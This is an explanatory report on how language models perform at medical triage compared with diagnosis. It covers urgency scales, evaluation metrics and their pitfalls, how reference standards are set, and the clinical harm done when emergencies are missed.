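# Diagnostic Accuracy and Triage Reliability of Language Models in High-Risk Medical Decisions

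## How does triage differ from diagnosis?

Diagnosis means identifying the illness behind a patient's symptoms. Triage means deciding how soon a patient needs care and where, and clinicians often have to do it before anyone knows the diagnosis. Members of the public now use language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, for both tasks, but a model that is good at one is not necessarily good at the other.

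In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi, Hugo and colleagues (2026) gave ChatGPT Health, the health service inside OpenAI's chatbot, the case of a 23-year-old with type 1 diabetes, a disease in which the body makes little or no insulin. The patient was thirsty, urinating a lot and mildly nauseated, but alert and able to keep down sips of fluid. Blood tests showed high sugar (320 mg/dL), raised ketones and a slightly acidic pH of 7.31.

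Diagnosis identifies the illness, and triage decides how soon it must be treated. Both answers are clear in this case. The patient has diabetic ketoacidosis, in which a shortage of insulin makes the body burn fat and release acids faster than it can clear them. The patient should go to an emergency department now, because ketoacidosis can worsen within hours and can kill. One reply correctly described the results as "most consistent with early or mild diabetic ketoacidosis" but advised seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. Four more of the 16 replies to this version of the case gave the same advice. Several of the five cited the patient's steady vital signs and ability to drink as reassuring, but the danger was that the patient's condition would worsen over the next day.

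Triage ranks patients by how urgently they need care, which can differ from how serious their illness is. A growing mole may be melanoma, a cancer that can kill, but the right advice in the same test was to see a doctor within weeks. A nurse who has just pricked a finger on a used needle may have no illness at all. The Emergency Nurses Association's *Emergency Severity Index Handbook* (2023) still puts that nurse in the second most urgent of five classes, because the drugs that prevent infection have to start soon.

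### The vocabulary

A clinician usually reaches a diagnosis through a differential diagnosis, a list of the illnesses that could explain the symptoms, often with the most likely at the top. The clinician then shortens the list through questions, examination and tests. Many studies of language models give the model credit if the right illness appears anywhere on its list.

Acuity is how urgently a patient needs care. Disposition is the course of action advised, such as staying at home, seeing a doctor or calling an ambulance. For someone already in an emergency department, it means admission, discharge or transfer. Acuity and disposition tend to correlate, but the Emergency Nurses Association warns nurses against inferring one from the other. A patient who arrives unresponsive from low blood sugar belongs in the most urgent class but may well go home the same day once treatment has reversed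 the cause. Chatbots usually give users only a disposition, so researchers have to infer the model's estimate of acuity from that advice.

Triage began on the battlefield. Basu (2026), in *AI Needs to Be Trained to Sort Patients Better*, traces its guiding rule to Dominique-Jean Larrey, a French army surgeon of the 1790s. Armies had always sorted their wounded, but Larrey treated the most dangerously wounded first, whatever their rank, and later extended the rule to enemy soldiers. Basu adds that any system with limited capacity must sort patients somehow, and that one that refused would serve whoever arrived first or shouted loudest.

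### Deciding early, with little to go on

Emergency department triage is fast and starts from very little information. Zhu, Shi and Zhou (2026), in *ELICITED*, describe what a clinician may have when a patient walks in: a brief complaint, a first set of vital signs and what they can see of the patient. The same complaint can be minor or serious depending on when it began, whether it is getting worse, what other symptoms came with it and which medicines the patient takes. The clinician has to learn most of this in a short conversation, seeking only the facts that could change the urgency rather than a full history.

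A differential diagnosis ranks illnesses by probability. Triage must also weigh the harm from delaying care for each one, so the worst plausible cause can matter more than the most likely one. Fever in a patient on chemotherapy may well come from an ordinary virus, but it may also come from an infection that a weakened immune system cannot contain, so the Emergency Nurses Association puts every chemotherapy patient with a fever in the second most urgent class. That class is also the minimum for a baby under four weeks old with a temperature above 38°C. In either case, a physician could be right that the cause is probably viral and still be wrong to send the patient home.

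When information is missing, a diagnosis can stay open until a test settles it, but in triage someone has to act anyway, and the safe rule is to treat the missing information as a reason for urgency. If a patient arrives confused and nobody knows their history, the Association instructs the nurse to assume that the confusion is new and treat the case as high-risk. A language model that instead assumes the most probable explanation will often do well at diagnosis but sometimes do badly at triage.

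### The Emergency Severity Index

Much of the research on hospital triage uses the Emergency Severity Index (ESI), which the emergency physicians Richard Wuerz and David Eitel devised in the late 1990s. The Emergency Nurses Association reports that 94% of emergency departments in the United States use it. A nurse assigns one of five levels, from 1 (most urgent) to 5 (least urgent), by asking up to four questions in a fixed order.

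The nurse first asks whether the patient needs an immediate lifesaving intervention, such as help with breathing or an epinephrine injection for a severe allergic reaction. If so, the patient is level 1 and the questions stop. If not, the nurse asks whether the patient is in a high-risk situation, is newly confused or lethargic, or is in severe pain or distress. A patient is high-risk if their condition "could easily deteriorate" or their symptoms suggest something that needs time-sensitive treatment. High-risk patients are level 2, including those with chest pain that might be a heart attack or with signs of a stroke.

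Everyone else counts as stable, and the nurse estimates how many kinds of resource their visit will take. Two or more kinds mean level 3, one means level 4 and none means level 5. Blood tests count as one resource no matter how many are done, and an X-ray counts as another, but tablets and crutches do not count. Finally, the nurse checks these patients' vital signs. In an adult, a pulse above 100, more than 20 breaths a minute or an oxygen saturation below 92% is a reason to reconsider the level.

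The young patient with diabetes shows how a later triage step can catch what an earlier one missed. The patient is awake and drinking, so level 1 does not apply. A nurse who suspected ketoacidosis would stop at the second question and assign level 2. One who missed it would count blood tests and intravenous fluids and reach level 3, but the patient's pulse of 104, just over the limit, would then prompt the nurse to reconsider.

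In the Emergency Severity Index (ESI), nurses assign levels 1 and 2 to patients in danger. They assign levels 3 to 5 to patients they judge safe to wait, mostly according to how much work they expect each patient to require. A one-level error from 2 to 3 therefore classifies a patient in danger as safe to wait. Unlike the Australasian, Canadian and Manchester scales, the ESI does not limit how long a patient at each level may wait for a physician.

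### The scale for advice to the public

Someone at home with a phone has to make an earlier decision about whether to go anywhere for care at all. Ramaswamy and colleagues used a four-letter scale for this decision and required ChatGPT Health to choose exactly one letter.

| Level | Advice | A case for which it is the correct answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | Monitor at home | Viral sore throat with mild fever |
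| B | See a doctor in the next few weeks | A growing mole |
| C | See a doctor within 24 to 48 hours | New chest pain on exertion |
| D | Go to the emergency department now | Headache, fever and a stiff neck (bacterial meningitis) |

Three physicians classified each case independently and then agreed on an answer. For some cases they accepted either of two neighbouring levels. For example, either C or D is correct for pain in the lower right abdomen that points to appendicitis. The scale has no level for "be seen today", so the boundary between C and D matters a good deal. *AcuityBench* (2026), a set of cases for testing how well models judge urgency, also separates the cases on which physicians agreed from those on which they did not.

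The lettered scale and the ESI are not interchangeable. Patients with an ESI level are already in a hospital, so one whom a nurse ranks too low at least waits near staff who may notice a change. A patient who receives a C instead of a D stays home overnight, perhaps alone. The scales also run in opposite directions, since D is the most urgent letter and 5 is the least urgent ESI level.

### Two directions of error

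Studies judge triage decisions against a reference standard, the answer they treat as correct, which usually comes from a panel of physicians or from what later happened to the patient. Under-triage means assigning a patient a lower urgency than the reference standard does, and over-triage means assigning a higher one. A false negative here is an emergency that the model does not refer for emergency care. On the lettered scale, every false negative is under-triage, but some under-triage involves no emergency, such as a B where C was correct. The C given to the patient with ketoacidosis was only one level too low, but it was still a false negative.

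Under-triage delays treatment for urgent conditions. Zhu and colleagues point out that over-triage takes staff, beds and monitoring away from other patients, and Basu adds that it also leads to unnecessary tests and to bills that arrive weeks later.

Human triage, the natural comparison, is often inaccurate. Sax and colleagues (2023) compared the ESI levels of 5.3 million adult visits to 21 emergency departments with the care each visit turned out to require. In Basu's account of the results, the level was too high in 28.9% of visits and too low in 3.3%, or 176,131 visits. Of the patients who went on to need a lifesaving intervention, nurses had recognised only about two thirds as being among the sickest on arrival. Abdominal pain is especially hard to triage. The Emergency Nurses Association cites research in which up to 31% of patients with it received too low a level, as did just over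 half of those older than 80. A model that misses some emergencies is therefore not necessarily worse than a nurse, though someone consulting a chatbot at home may have no nurse to check its advice.

### Where language models come in

A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict which words are likely to come next, then trained further to answer questions. It cannot feel an abdomen or notice that a patient looks grey. Unless the user connects other data, it has only the words (and perhaps pictures) that the user supplies, and patients rarely know which details matter. According to Ranji in *Analyzing New Research on LLMs and Patient Triage*, models do well on the orderly case summaries that clinicians write and worse on the partial accounts that patients give.

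Software, some of it built on language models, now estimates urgency at several points before a patient reaches a clinician. In emergency departments, researchers have tested models on predicting the ESI level from a patient's record, and Zhu and colleagues have built simulated triage interviews in which the model must ask for missing facts. On nurse lines and in patient messaging portals, a first estimate of urgency can determine whether a message reaches someone quickly or, in Basu's phrase, "waits unseen in an inbox".

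Consumer chatbots have by far the widest reach. More than 300 million people a week bring health questions to ChatGPT, up from 230 million in January 2026, according to OpenAI figures in Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI makes Health in ChatGPT widely available, moving deeper into consumer health*. *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026), a Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 American adults in June, found that a quarter had used a chatbot to work out what was causing symptoms, and 15% to help decide whether to go to a doctor. But a person who asks only for the cause, and reads that it is probably a stomach bug, has received triage advice too. The products also keep changing. Ramaswamy and colleagues ran their test in January, and in June OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) reported that a newer model was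 better at recognising when someone may need urgent care.

### Two meanings of "reliable"

People who ask whether such a system is reliable may mean one of two things. The first is whether they can depend on it in dangerous cases. A chatbot that gives sound advice about sore throats and moles but bad advice to the one user with meningitis is unreliable in this sense, even though its average score would barely drop.

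The other meaning is repeatability, whether the same case gets the same answer when someone asks again or words it differently. Chatbots commonly choose words partly at random, so identical questions can produce different replies, and small changes in wording can also affect the answer. Ranji reports that Bean and colleagues (2026) found inconsistent responses to similar symptoms when members of the public consulted language models. In the ketoacidosis case, for example, all 16 versions had the same symptoms and blood results but differed in the patient's race and gender, whether the message mentioned an obstacle to getting care, and whether it included a remark that might sway the judgement. Eleven replies sent the patient to the emergency department and five did not.

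A model can be repeatable without being dependable on dangerous cases, and vice versa. One that answered C to all 16 versions would be perfectly repeatable but would miss the emergency every time. Repeatability is also much easier to check, because a tester only needs to ask the same question many times and compare the replies. Checking whether a model is dependable on dangerous cases requires a set of true emergencies and a correct answer for each. Physicians have to supply those answers, and they do not always agree on them.

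## How is triage performance measured?

Testers compare a model's replies with the correct answer for each case and summarize the results in a few numbers. Some common summary measures make a dangerous model look safe. In the simplest test, the model either refers the patient for emergency care or does not.

### The two-by-two table

Suppose 1,000 people describe their symptoms to model A and then to model B, and 50 of them have an emergency. For each model, the patients fall into four groups, depending on whether they have an emergency and whether the model advises emergency care.

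| | Emergency (50 patients) | No emergency (950 patients) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model refers | True positives: A 45, B 10 | False positives: A 95, B 60 |
| Model does not refer | False negatives: A 5, B 40 | True negatives: A 855, B 890 |

Sensitivity is the share of emergencies that the model refers, and specificity is the share of non-emergencies that it does not refer. Positive predictive value is the share of referred patients who have an emergency, and negative predictive value is the share of non-referred patients who do not have one.

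| Measure | Formula | Model A | Model B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy | (true positives + true negatives) / all patients | 90% | 90% |
| Sensitivity | true positives / all emergencies | 90% | 20% |
| Specificity | true negatives / all non-emergencies | 90% | 93.7% |
| Positive predictive value | true positives / all referred | 32.1% | 14.3% |
| Negative predictive value | true negatives / all not referred | 99.4% | 95.7% |

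Both models are 90% accurate, but A misses 10% of emergencies and B misses 80%. Accuracy doesn't reflect this difference because only 50 of the 1,000 patients have an emergency, so the score depends mostly on the other 950. A program that never referred anyone would be 95% accurate.

Negative predictive value is even more misleading, because it seems to tell patients whether they can safely follow a model's advice to stay at home. Model B's value is 95.7%, but 95% of these patients had no emergency, so B's advice to stay at home is less than one percentage point more likely to be right than the same advice given without reading the symptoms. Negative predictive value also depends on how common emergencies are. If half of the 1,000 patients had one, and both models kept the same sensitivity and specificity, it would fall to 90% for A and 54% for B. Whoever builds a test set chooses that proportion,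 so predictive values from a test do not carry over to a clinic or to the users of a chatbot.

Sensitivity should be reported with specificity, because a program that refers everyone has a sensitivity of 100%. Most models can be adjusted to refer patients more or less readily, which raises one measure and lowers the other. Researchers plot this trade-off as a ROC curve.

### One count of misses, several rates

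Papers often report an "under-triage rate" without making its denominator clear. Model B's 40 missed emergencies are 4.0% of all patients, 4.3% of the patients it did not refer, and 80% of the emergencies.

Trauma surgeons have argued about this choice for years. *A prospective stepped wedge cohort evaluation of the new national trauma team* (Linder, Holmberg et al., 2019) studied the rules five Swedish hospitals use to decide whether to call a full trauma team. Under the old rules, 50 severely injured patients did not get one. Dividing those 50 by all 93 severely injured patients gives 53.8%. The standard "matrix" method instead divides them by all 1,037 patients for whom no full team came, which gives 4.8%. That is just inside the American College of Surgeons' recommended limit of 5%, which Model B would also pass.

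The two rates can move in opposite directions. New rules in the Swedish hospitals nearly halved the number of smaller alerts, mostly for people with trivial injuries, which shrank the matrix method's denominator. The method's under-triage rate rose to 7.1%, while the share of severely injured patients without a full team fell to 49.4%. Neither change was statistically significant. For patient safety, the useful denominator is the number of true emergencies.

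### Several levels of urgency

With four or five levels, the simplest score is exact match, the share of cases in which the model's level equals the reference level. Mismatches are either over-triage (too urgent) or under-triage (not urgent enough). Heerschap, Foote and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Acuity Accuracy*, gave 10,030 emergency department cases to a triage tool built on OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and compared its ESI levels with those recorded by nurses. The tool matched the nurse in 57.5% of cases, chose a more urgent level in 29.5% and a less urgent one in 13.1%. The study also reports an "acceptable" accuracy of 86.1%, which counts a level one step too urgent as correct. This allowance is reasonable for safety, but it means that most over-triage is scored as correct.

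Exact match shows neither the direction nor the size of errors. The overall under-triage rate shows the direction but averages over patients who face very different risks. The tool's overall rate was 13.1%, but it assigned a less urgent level to 67.1% of the patients whom nurses had put in level 1. Nearly all of these errors put the patient in level 2, which still marks them as in danger, so the result is less alarming than it first looks. The overall rate also depends on the mix of cases. Patients at the least urgent level cannot be under-triaged, so a test full of sore throats will produce a low rate however the model triages heart attacks.

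Many papers report macro-F1 as their main metric. The F1 score for each triage level is the harmonic mean of sensitivity and positive predictive value, and macro-F1 is the average across levels, so a rare level counts as much as a common one. This improves on accuracy but still combines missed emergencies and false alarms in one score. *CARE-Bench* (Hua, Na and Ayubcha, 2026) tested 11 models on whether their replies asked for more information, advised self-care, or recommended routine or urgent care. A short instruction to be brief, safe and action-oriented raised the macro-F1 of one medical model, HuatuoGPT-o1, by 18.9 points, but the model still failed to recommend urgent care in 56.9% of the cases that needed it.

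Hua and colleagues report several error rates side by side. When both models received the same instruction, GPT-5.5 missed only 9.8% of urgent cases but recommended professional care in 56.9% of the cases that did not yet need it. Gemini Pro made that unneeded recommendation in only 14.6% of cases, but failed to recommend professional care in 63.7% of the cases that needed it. The models' macro-F1 scores, 50.3 for GPT-5.5 and 46.9 for Gemini Pro, are close enough that a reader might think they perform almost equally well.

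### How far off is too far?

Severe under-triage usually means an error of two or more levels. The cumulative rate is a more general measure, defined as the share of all cases that a model places at least r levels too low. The ordinary under-triage rate uses r = 1, and the severe rate uses r = 2. Zhu and colleagues use this measure in their simulated triage interviews, where the ranking of the models changes with r. Results for a single value of r can hide whether a model makes many small errors or a few large ones.

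Raising r also excludes errors that matter from the count. An emergency that gets a C instead of a D, as in the ketoacidosis case, would not appear in a severe under-triage rate. Some researchers classify errors by their clinical meaning instead of the number of levels missed. *Domain-Adapted Small Language Models for Reliable Clinical Triage* (2026) counts under-triage as "significant" whenever a patient at ESI level 2 receives level 3, 4 or 5, because that change takes a patient in danger out of the high-risk group. "Severe" under-triage in one paper and "significant" under-triage in another can therefore refer to quite different errors.

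### IyawoBench

*IyawoBench v2.0* (Gabriel and Olawuyi, 2026) provides the clearest example of a perfect score that conceals a one-level error. It tested three models on 200 invented fever cases, whose features follow the statistics of 1,200 real visits to primary health centres in Oyo State, Nigeria. For each case, the model had to choose between treating the patient at the health centre, referring them to hospital today, and referring them now. The correct answer was "now" for 100 cases, "today" for 60 and "treat here" for 40.

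Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, recommended referral "now" for 23 of the 100 emergencies and "today" for the other 77. The emergencies included bacterial meningitis, cerebral malaria and severe pneumonia, for which a delay of hours can be fatal. The first version of the benchmark used a lenient safety score, the share of emergencies for which the model did not answer "treat here", and the model scored 100%. Under strict sensitivity, which accepts only "now", it scored 23%. Its severe under-triage rate was zero, but it placed 106 of the 200 cases a level too low. These were the 77 emergencies and 29 of the patients who should have gone to hospital that day.

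The lenient score also counts any answer other than "treat here" as safe, even one that the scoring program cannot read. *IyàwóBench* (Gabriel, Olawuyi and colleagues, 2026), which introduced the score, tested six models, and two of them wrote their answers in a form the program could not read. Those two got 1.0% and 0.5% of the cases right, but both scored 100% for safety.

Strict sensitivity is the better measure, but a program that always answers "now" would score 100% on it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 referred all 100 emergencies immediately, but it also sent 51 of the 60 "today" patients to hospital at once and kept only 21 of the 40 mild cases at the health centre. Llama 3.1 8B kept 38 of those 40, a difference that matters in a district with one crowded hospital.

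Gabriel and Olawuyi try to settle such comparisons by assigning a penalty to each error. In their balanced scenario, the penalty is 20 points for sending an emergency home, 8 for referring it "today", and 3 for rushing a mild case to hospital. A model's score is its average penalty per patient. With weights that penalize missed emergencies most heavily, referring everyone immediately had the lowest average penalty, and with weights that penalize over-referral, Llama 3.1 8B came first. However, the paper's figures for the balanced scenario do not follow from its own counts. Applying the printed weights to those counts gives Claude Sonnet 4.6 at most 0.90 points per patient, not the reported 1.91, and puts it ahead of Llama 3.3 70B, which the paper ranks first. The best model still depends on the weights, but the published ranking is a poor guide to which model to use.

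### Weighted kappa

Studies of hospital triage often report kappa, a measure of agreement that corrects for chance. Kappa is the observed agreement minus the agreement expected by chance, divided by the largest value that difference could have (1 minus the chance agreement). A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no better than chance. In the 1,000-patient example, model A has a kappa of 0.43 and model B has a kappa of 0.12, though both are 90% accurate.

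Weighted kappa adds partial credit for near misses. With the usual quadratic weights, the penalty grows with the square of the distance, so errors of one, two and three levels carry penalties of 1, 4 and 9. *A multi-national observational study on the concordance between the translational triage tool* defends these weights for triage, arguing that moving a patient from red to yellow is less serious than moving one from red to green. Mirhaghi (2015), in *Comment on Alquraini et al*, objects that with these weights, one-level disagreements count for almost nothing. Few patients are at the extremes of a triage scale, so large disagreements are rare and the coefficient comes out too high.

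The Nigerian counts support the objection. Llama 3.1 8B delayed 77 of 100 emergencies. Its answers give an unweighted kappa of 0.24, but quadratic weights raise it to between 0.56 and 0.58, which many readers would call moderate agreement. Weighted kappa also does not reflect the direction of errors. It would stay the same if every under-triage became an over-triage of the same size, and vice versa.

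This measure is still useful for comparing a model with people, because most studies of human triage report it. *Auditing Sex/Gender Disparities in Emergency Triage with LLM-based Paired Comparisons* (2025) used it mainly to choose a model to imitate triage at Bordeaux University Hospital. The chosen model scored 0.718, within the range of 0.61 to 0.81 that earlier studies had found between human experts. This suggests that the model assigns triage levels much as the hospital's staff do, but it doesn't show how many emergencies the model would miss.

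### No misses in a small sample

True emergencies are rare in ordinary health questions, so even a large test may contain few of them. *Few-Shot Large Language Models for Actionable Triage Categorization of Online Patient Inquiries* (Zhou and Li, 2026) sorted 300 messages sent to an online medical service into four levels: self-care, a scheduled visit, urgent review within 24 to 48 hours, and emergency referral. Only 26 were emergencies. The four best language models each had a severe under-triage rate of zero, meaning none put an emergency two or more levels too low.

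Claude Haiku 4.5 had the highest sensitivity, identifying 17 of the 26 emergencies (65%). It assigned the other nine to review within 24 to 48 hours. With so few cases, the sensitivity estimate is imprecise, and the paper reports a 95% interval of 46% to 85%.

The paper reports an interval from zero to zero for severe misses, which cannot be right. The interval comes from bootstrapping, which draws thousands of new samples from the observed cases to see how much a result varies. When the observed cases contain no severe misses, no new sample can contain any, so the interval shows no uncertainty.

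A better method is to calculate how high the true error rate could be when a test finds no errors. If a model severely under-triages a fraction p of emergencies, the chance of seeing no such error in 26 independent cases is (1 − p)^26. For a model that makes the error once in 20 emergencies, that chance is 26%. The usual upper limit is the value of p at which the chance drops to 5%. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies from the bench* gives the general formula, 1 − 0.05^(1/n) for n cases without an event. For 26 cases the limit is 10.9%, so the results of Zhou and Li are compatible with a model that puts about one emergency in nine at least two levels too low.

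If a model misses no emergencies in a test, the rule of three puts the upper limit on its true miss rate at about 3 divided by n, the number of emergencies tested. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends this rule for samples larger than 30. After 100 emergencies without a miss, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%, and lowering the limit to 1% takes roughly 300. For a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users, missing 1% of emergencies would still affect many people.

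Asking a tool the same question repeatedly shows how much its answers vary, but it does not add independent cases to the sample. Heerschap and colleagues ran four cases of pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs, 20 times each. The 80 replies cover only four patients, and a tool that handles those four well may fail on a fifth. The formula assumes independent cases, so n should be 4 here. Hua and colleagues account for the same problem by resampling whole cases when they calculate intervals, since one case can supply up to three of their test messages.

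### Where the correct answers come from

All of these measures depend on the reference standard being correct, but no test can confirm how urgent a case is the way a biopsy can confirm a diagnosis. Researchers instead choose among four imperfect substitutes.

Physician panels are the most direct way to set the correct answer, because the physicians can judge the same text that the model receives. However, the panels of five emergency physicians used to build *AcuityBench* split on 217 of 667 cases. A study can drop such cases, which makes the test easier than real life, or accept more than one answer, which makes some errors impossible to count. Even when physicians agree, they may be wrong, because they all lack the facts that the short text leaves out.

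Labels based on guidelines are consistent and easy to check, but someone still has to apply the guideline. One author labelled the cases in IyawoBench using international and Nigerian treatment guidelines, and no panel of physicians checked the labels. The labels also depend closely on the disease behind each invented case, so all 30 cases of bacterial meningitis are labelled "refer now". A health worker seeing a feverish child does not yet know the disease, so a label based on the diagnosis can mark an answer as wrong when it was reasonable given the facts available. Zhou and Li wrote their own guideline and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 apply it first. Two researchers, who were not acting as a clinical panel, then changed 38% of its labels, and another pair might have changed a different set.

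Hundreds of thousands of recorded nurse triage scores exist, and they reflect real practice. They also include nurses' mistakes, so a model that catches an emergency the nurse missed is marked wrong for over-triage, while missing the same emergency is marked correct. The comparison can also be unfair when the model has less information than the nurse. In the study by Heerschap and colleagues, the nurses could see their patients and read their vital signs, but the tool could do neither. Some of its apparent errors may be sensible given the information it had.

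Some studies judge triage by later outcomes, such as death or admission to intensive care, which don't depend on the opinions of the people doing the triage. Hospital admission is the most common. *Performance of triage systems in emergency care*, a review of 33 triage systems, found 47 studies that used it, compared with 13 that used admission to intensive care and 12 that used death in the emergency department. But outcomes also depend on what happens after triage, including treatment. *Development of outcomes for evaluating emergency care triage* gives the example of anaphylactic shock, a severe allergic reaction. If triage misses it but prompt treatment keeps the patient alive and out of intensive care, a study based on those outcomes won't count the error. Conversely, if a nurse correctly gives a patient high priority and treatment works, the mild outcome makes the decision look like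 over-triage. Admission also depends on the patient's other illnesses and on local practice.

Some researchers combine several signs of urgency to reduce these faults. *Validity of the Manchester Triage System in emergency care* did this for almost 300,000 visits, using signs chosen by an expert panel, and still describes the result as a proxy for true urgency. For advice to the public, a panel that sees only the patient's message is probably still the fairest standard, provided the study reports how often the panel members disagreed.

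### How diagnostic tests are scored

The model's task in diagnostic benchmarks is usually easier. A common score is top-k accuracy, which gives the model credit if the right illness appears anywhere in the first k entries of its list. With k set to 5, a model that listed a stomach bug, influenza, food poisoning, a urinary infection and diabetic ketoacidosis for the young patient with diabetes would get full credit. It would lose no points for the four wrong entries or for putting the dangerous one last. This scoring makes some sense for a model that assists a clinician, who can order the test that identifies the right entry.

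Triage advice has to be a single recommendation because the patient can follow only one course of action. Every unnecessary referral lowers specificity. Diagnostic scores weight all illnesses equally, so a missed case of meningitis counts the same as a missed tension headache.

Diagnosis and triage scores can differ widely on the same cases. Heerschap and colleagues ran a second tool on four cases of worsening myasthenia gravis, a disease that weakens the muscles and can stop a patient breathing. The tool combined a language model with fixed questions and a statistical model. In 80 replies, it never gave myasthenia gravis as its main diagnosis, but the ESI level it gave most often was correct in all four cases.

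Scoring a chatbot's triage requires deciding which action its reply advises, a step that scoring a list of diagnoses doesn't need. In an example from Hua and colleagues, a user wrote only "I feel dizzy. What should I do?" ChatGPT told the user to sit down and sip water, listed a dozen reasons to call an ambulance, and ended with questions about the symptoms. A differential diagnosis that included every possibility would have scored well, but this reply had to be reduced to one action before its triage could be scored. Hua and colleagues used GPT-5.5 to assign an action to each reply and had two people check 120 of its decisions. One reviewer agreed with 95% of them and the other with 85%. Agreement rose to 99% and 95% on whether a reply recommended urgent care.

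## What happens to patients when an urgent case is missed?

Missing an emergency harms the patient mainly by delaying treatment. The harm from a delay depends on the illness, and researchers have measured it for some emergencies.

### How delay becomes harm

Most strokes begin when a clot blocks an artery in the brain. Tissue at the centre of the affected area dies within minutes, while the tissue around it can survive for some hours on blood from neighbouring vessels. *Time Is Brain—Quantified* (Saver, 2006) estimated that a typical untreated stroke in a large artery destroys 1.9 million neurons a minute. Alteplase, a drug that dissolves clots, can save some of the surrounding tissue. *Effect of treatment delay, age, and stroke severity on the effects of intravenous thrombolysis* (Emberson et al., 2014) pooled nine trials with 6,756 patients. For every 100 patients treated within three hours,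 about 10 more recovered with little or no disability than would have without the drug. For every 100 treated between three and four and a half hours, about 5 more did. Doctors can remove some clots with a catheter up to a day after the stroke, but only in selected patients. A patient who follows advice to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours will therefore usually miss the chance of both treatments.

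In a heart attack, the muscle beyond a blocked coronary artery dies over several hours, and the heart can develop a fatal rhythm at any point. *Time Delay to Treatment and Mortality in Primary Angioplasty for Acute Myocardial Infarction* (De Luca et al., 2004) followed 1,791 patients whose doctors had reopened the artery with a balloon. Each extra 30 minutes between first symptoms and the procedure was associated with a 7.5% relative increase in the risk of death within a year, so a 5% risk would become about 5.4%.

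Sepsis is a reaction to infection that damages the body's own organs. *Time to Treatment and Mortality during Mandated Emergency Care for Sepsis* (Seymour et al., 2017) found that among 49,331 patients in New York State, the odds of dying in hospital rose by 4% with each hour's wait for antibiotics. *Duration of Hypotension before Initiation of Effective Antimicrobial Therapy* (Kumar et al., 2006) looked only at septic shock, in which blood pressure has already collapsed, and found that each hour of delay over the first six hours cut survival by an average of 7.6%. Each hour of delay probably does more harm as the illness advances. The New York study measured delay only from when hospital staff suspected sepsis, so the 4% figure does not cover time lost at home. Bacterial meningitis can lead to sepsis and also makes the brain swell, and a patient who seems to have influenza in the morning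 can be dying by night.

Diabetic ketoacidosis makes itself worse. High blood sugar draws water out through the kidneys, and the resulting dehydration pushes sugar and acid higher still. Then the patient starts to vomit and can no longer replace the fluid. Shifts in potassium can stop the heart, and in children the brain can swell. Hospitals treat the condition very successfully once the patient arrives, and no well-established figure exists for how much harm each hour of delay does. But several of ChatGPT Health's replies treated the ability to drink as reassuring, and that is one of the first abilities a patient loses as the condition worsens.

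In severe asthma, the airways tighten and fill with mucus until the breathing muscles tire, sometimes within an hour or two. An exhausted patient can look calmer and wheeze less just before breathing fails. *Why Asthma Still Kills* (Royal College of Physicians, 2014) reviewed 195 deaths in the United Kingdom. Of these patients, 87 (45%) died without seeking medical help or before emergency care could begin.

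### Under-triage inside a hospital

Nurses also miss emergencies. *Evaluation of Version 4 of the Emergency Severity Index* (Sax, Warton and colleagues, 2023) classed 32.2% of 5.3 million visits in northern California as mistriaged and 3.3% as under-triaged. A panel of five physicians and three nurses listed the treatments that mark a patient as critically ill, and a program applied the list to the record of each visit. This method judges nurses with hindsight, so a triage decision can count as an error if the patient unexpectedly got worse an hour later.

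About a third of the under-triaged visits (57,794, or 1.1% of all visits) were "meaningful" by the study's definition, which mostly means that a patient assigned level 3 or 4 turned out to need critical treatment. The rate was much higher among the sickest patients. Of those who needed a lifesaving intervention within an hour of arriving, 46.8% had been assigned level 2 and 14.1% levels 3 to 5. Some patients with septic shock who needed a ventilator had been assigned level 3. Black patients had an 18.5% higher risk of under-triage than White patients, after adjustment for other differences. People taking insulin or certain other diabetes drugs had a 30% higher risk than people not taking them.

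The 2023 study did not look at what happened to patients after triage. *Emergency Department Triage Accuracy and Delays in Care for High-Risk Conditions* (Sax, Warton and colleagues, 2025) does so in part, using 5,929 patients from the same hospitals. All had one of three diagnoses: bleeding around the brain (subarachnoid haemorrhage), a tear in the wall of the body's main artery (aortic dissection), or a heart attack with ST elevation on the ECG, which usually means a completely blocked heart artery. By a definition like the 2023 study's, nurses had under-triaged 36.7% of them.

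| Condition | Patients at level 3 | Minutes to order for key test (correctly triaged / under-triaged) | Minutes to drug order | Minutes in the department |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bleeding around the brain | 39.2% | 12.8 / 15.2 | 85.0 / 118.3 | 142.6 / 150.3 |
| Aortic dissection | 30.4% | 37.2 / 46.1 | 30.7 / 48.3 | 295 / 359 |
| Heart attack | 16.1% | Less than a minute apart | Not measured | Not compared |

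The paper's abstract assigns the two drug delays to the wrong conditions, so the table uses the full results. The delay for bleeding around the brain is hard to interpret because doctors disagree on how much lowering blood pressure helps these patients. The extra 64 minutes for aortic dissection is more worrying because it delays the patient's departure for definitive care, often surgery.

Under-triage made almost no difference to the heart attack patients. All 21 departments let nurses order an ECG, a recording of the heart's electrical activity, without waiting for a doctor, and they typically did so within five minutes, whatever the patient's triage level. Widespread use of this quick test made up for the triage error. No such test exists for a torn aorta, and Sax and colleagues found that more than half of the patients with this condition had atypical symptoms.

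The 2025 study measured delays rather than deaths, so it cannot show how many patients were harmed by under-triage. It also excludes patients who died before they were diagnosed.

### Why a miss at home can be worse

The delays in that study range from minutes to about an hour. A chatbot that answers "see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours" can delay care by a day or more. According to earlier research that Sax and colleagues cite, a tear in the aorta near the heart kills 0.5% to 2% of patients for each hour after symptoms begin. If that rate stayed constant, roughly 0.5% to 2% of patients would die during an extra 64 minutes, and 11% to 38% during an extra 24 hours. The constant rate is a simplification, but it shows the rough difference in scale.

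Hospital staff may catch the mistake while the patient waits, for example when a nurse checks vital signs or a standing rule triggers an ECG. According to Zhu and colleagues, good triage includes making sure patients know which changes to report while they wait. At home, the patient or a relative has to notice the change and decide that it outweighs the advice they already have. A chatbot can reduce the risk that they fail to do so by naming the signs that mean the user should go to hospital at once, but only if the user recognises those signs and is well enough to act.

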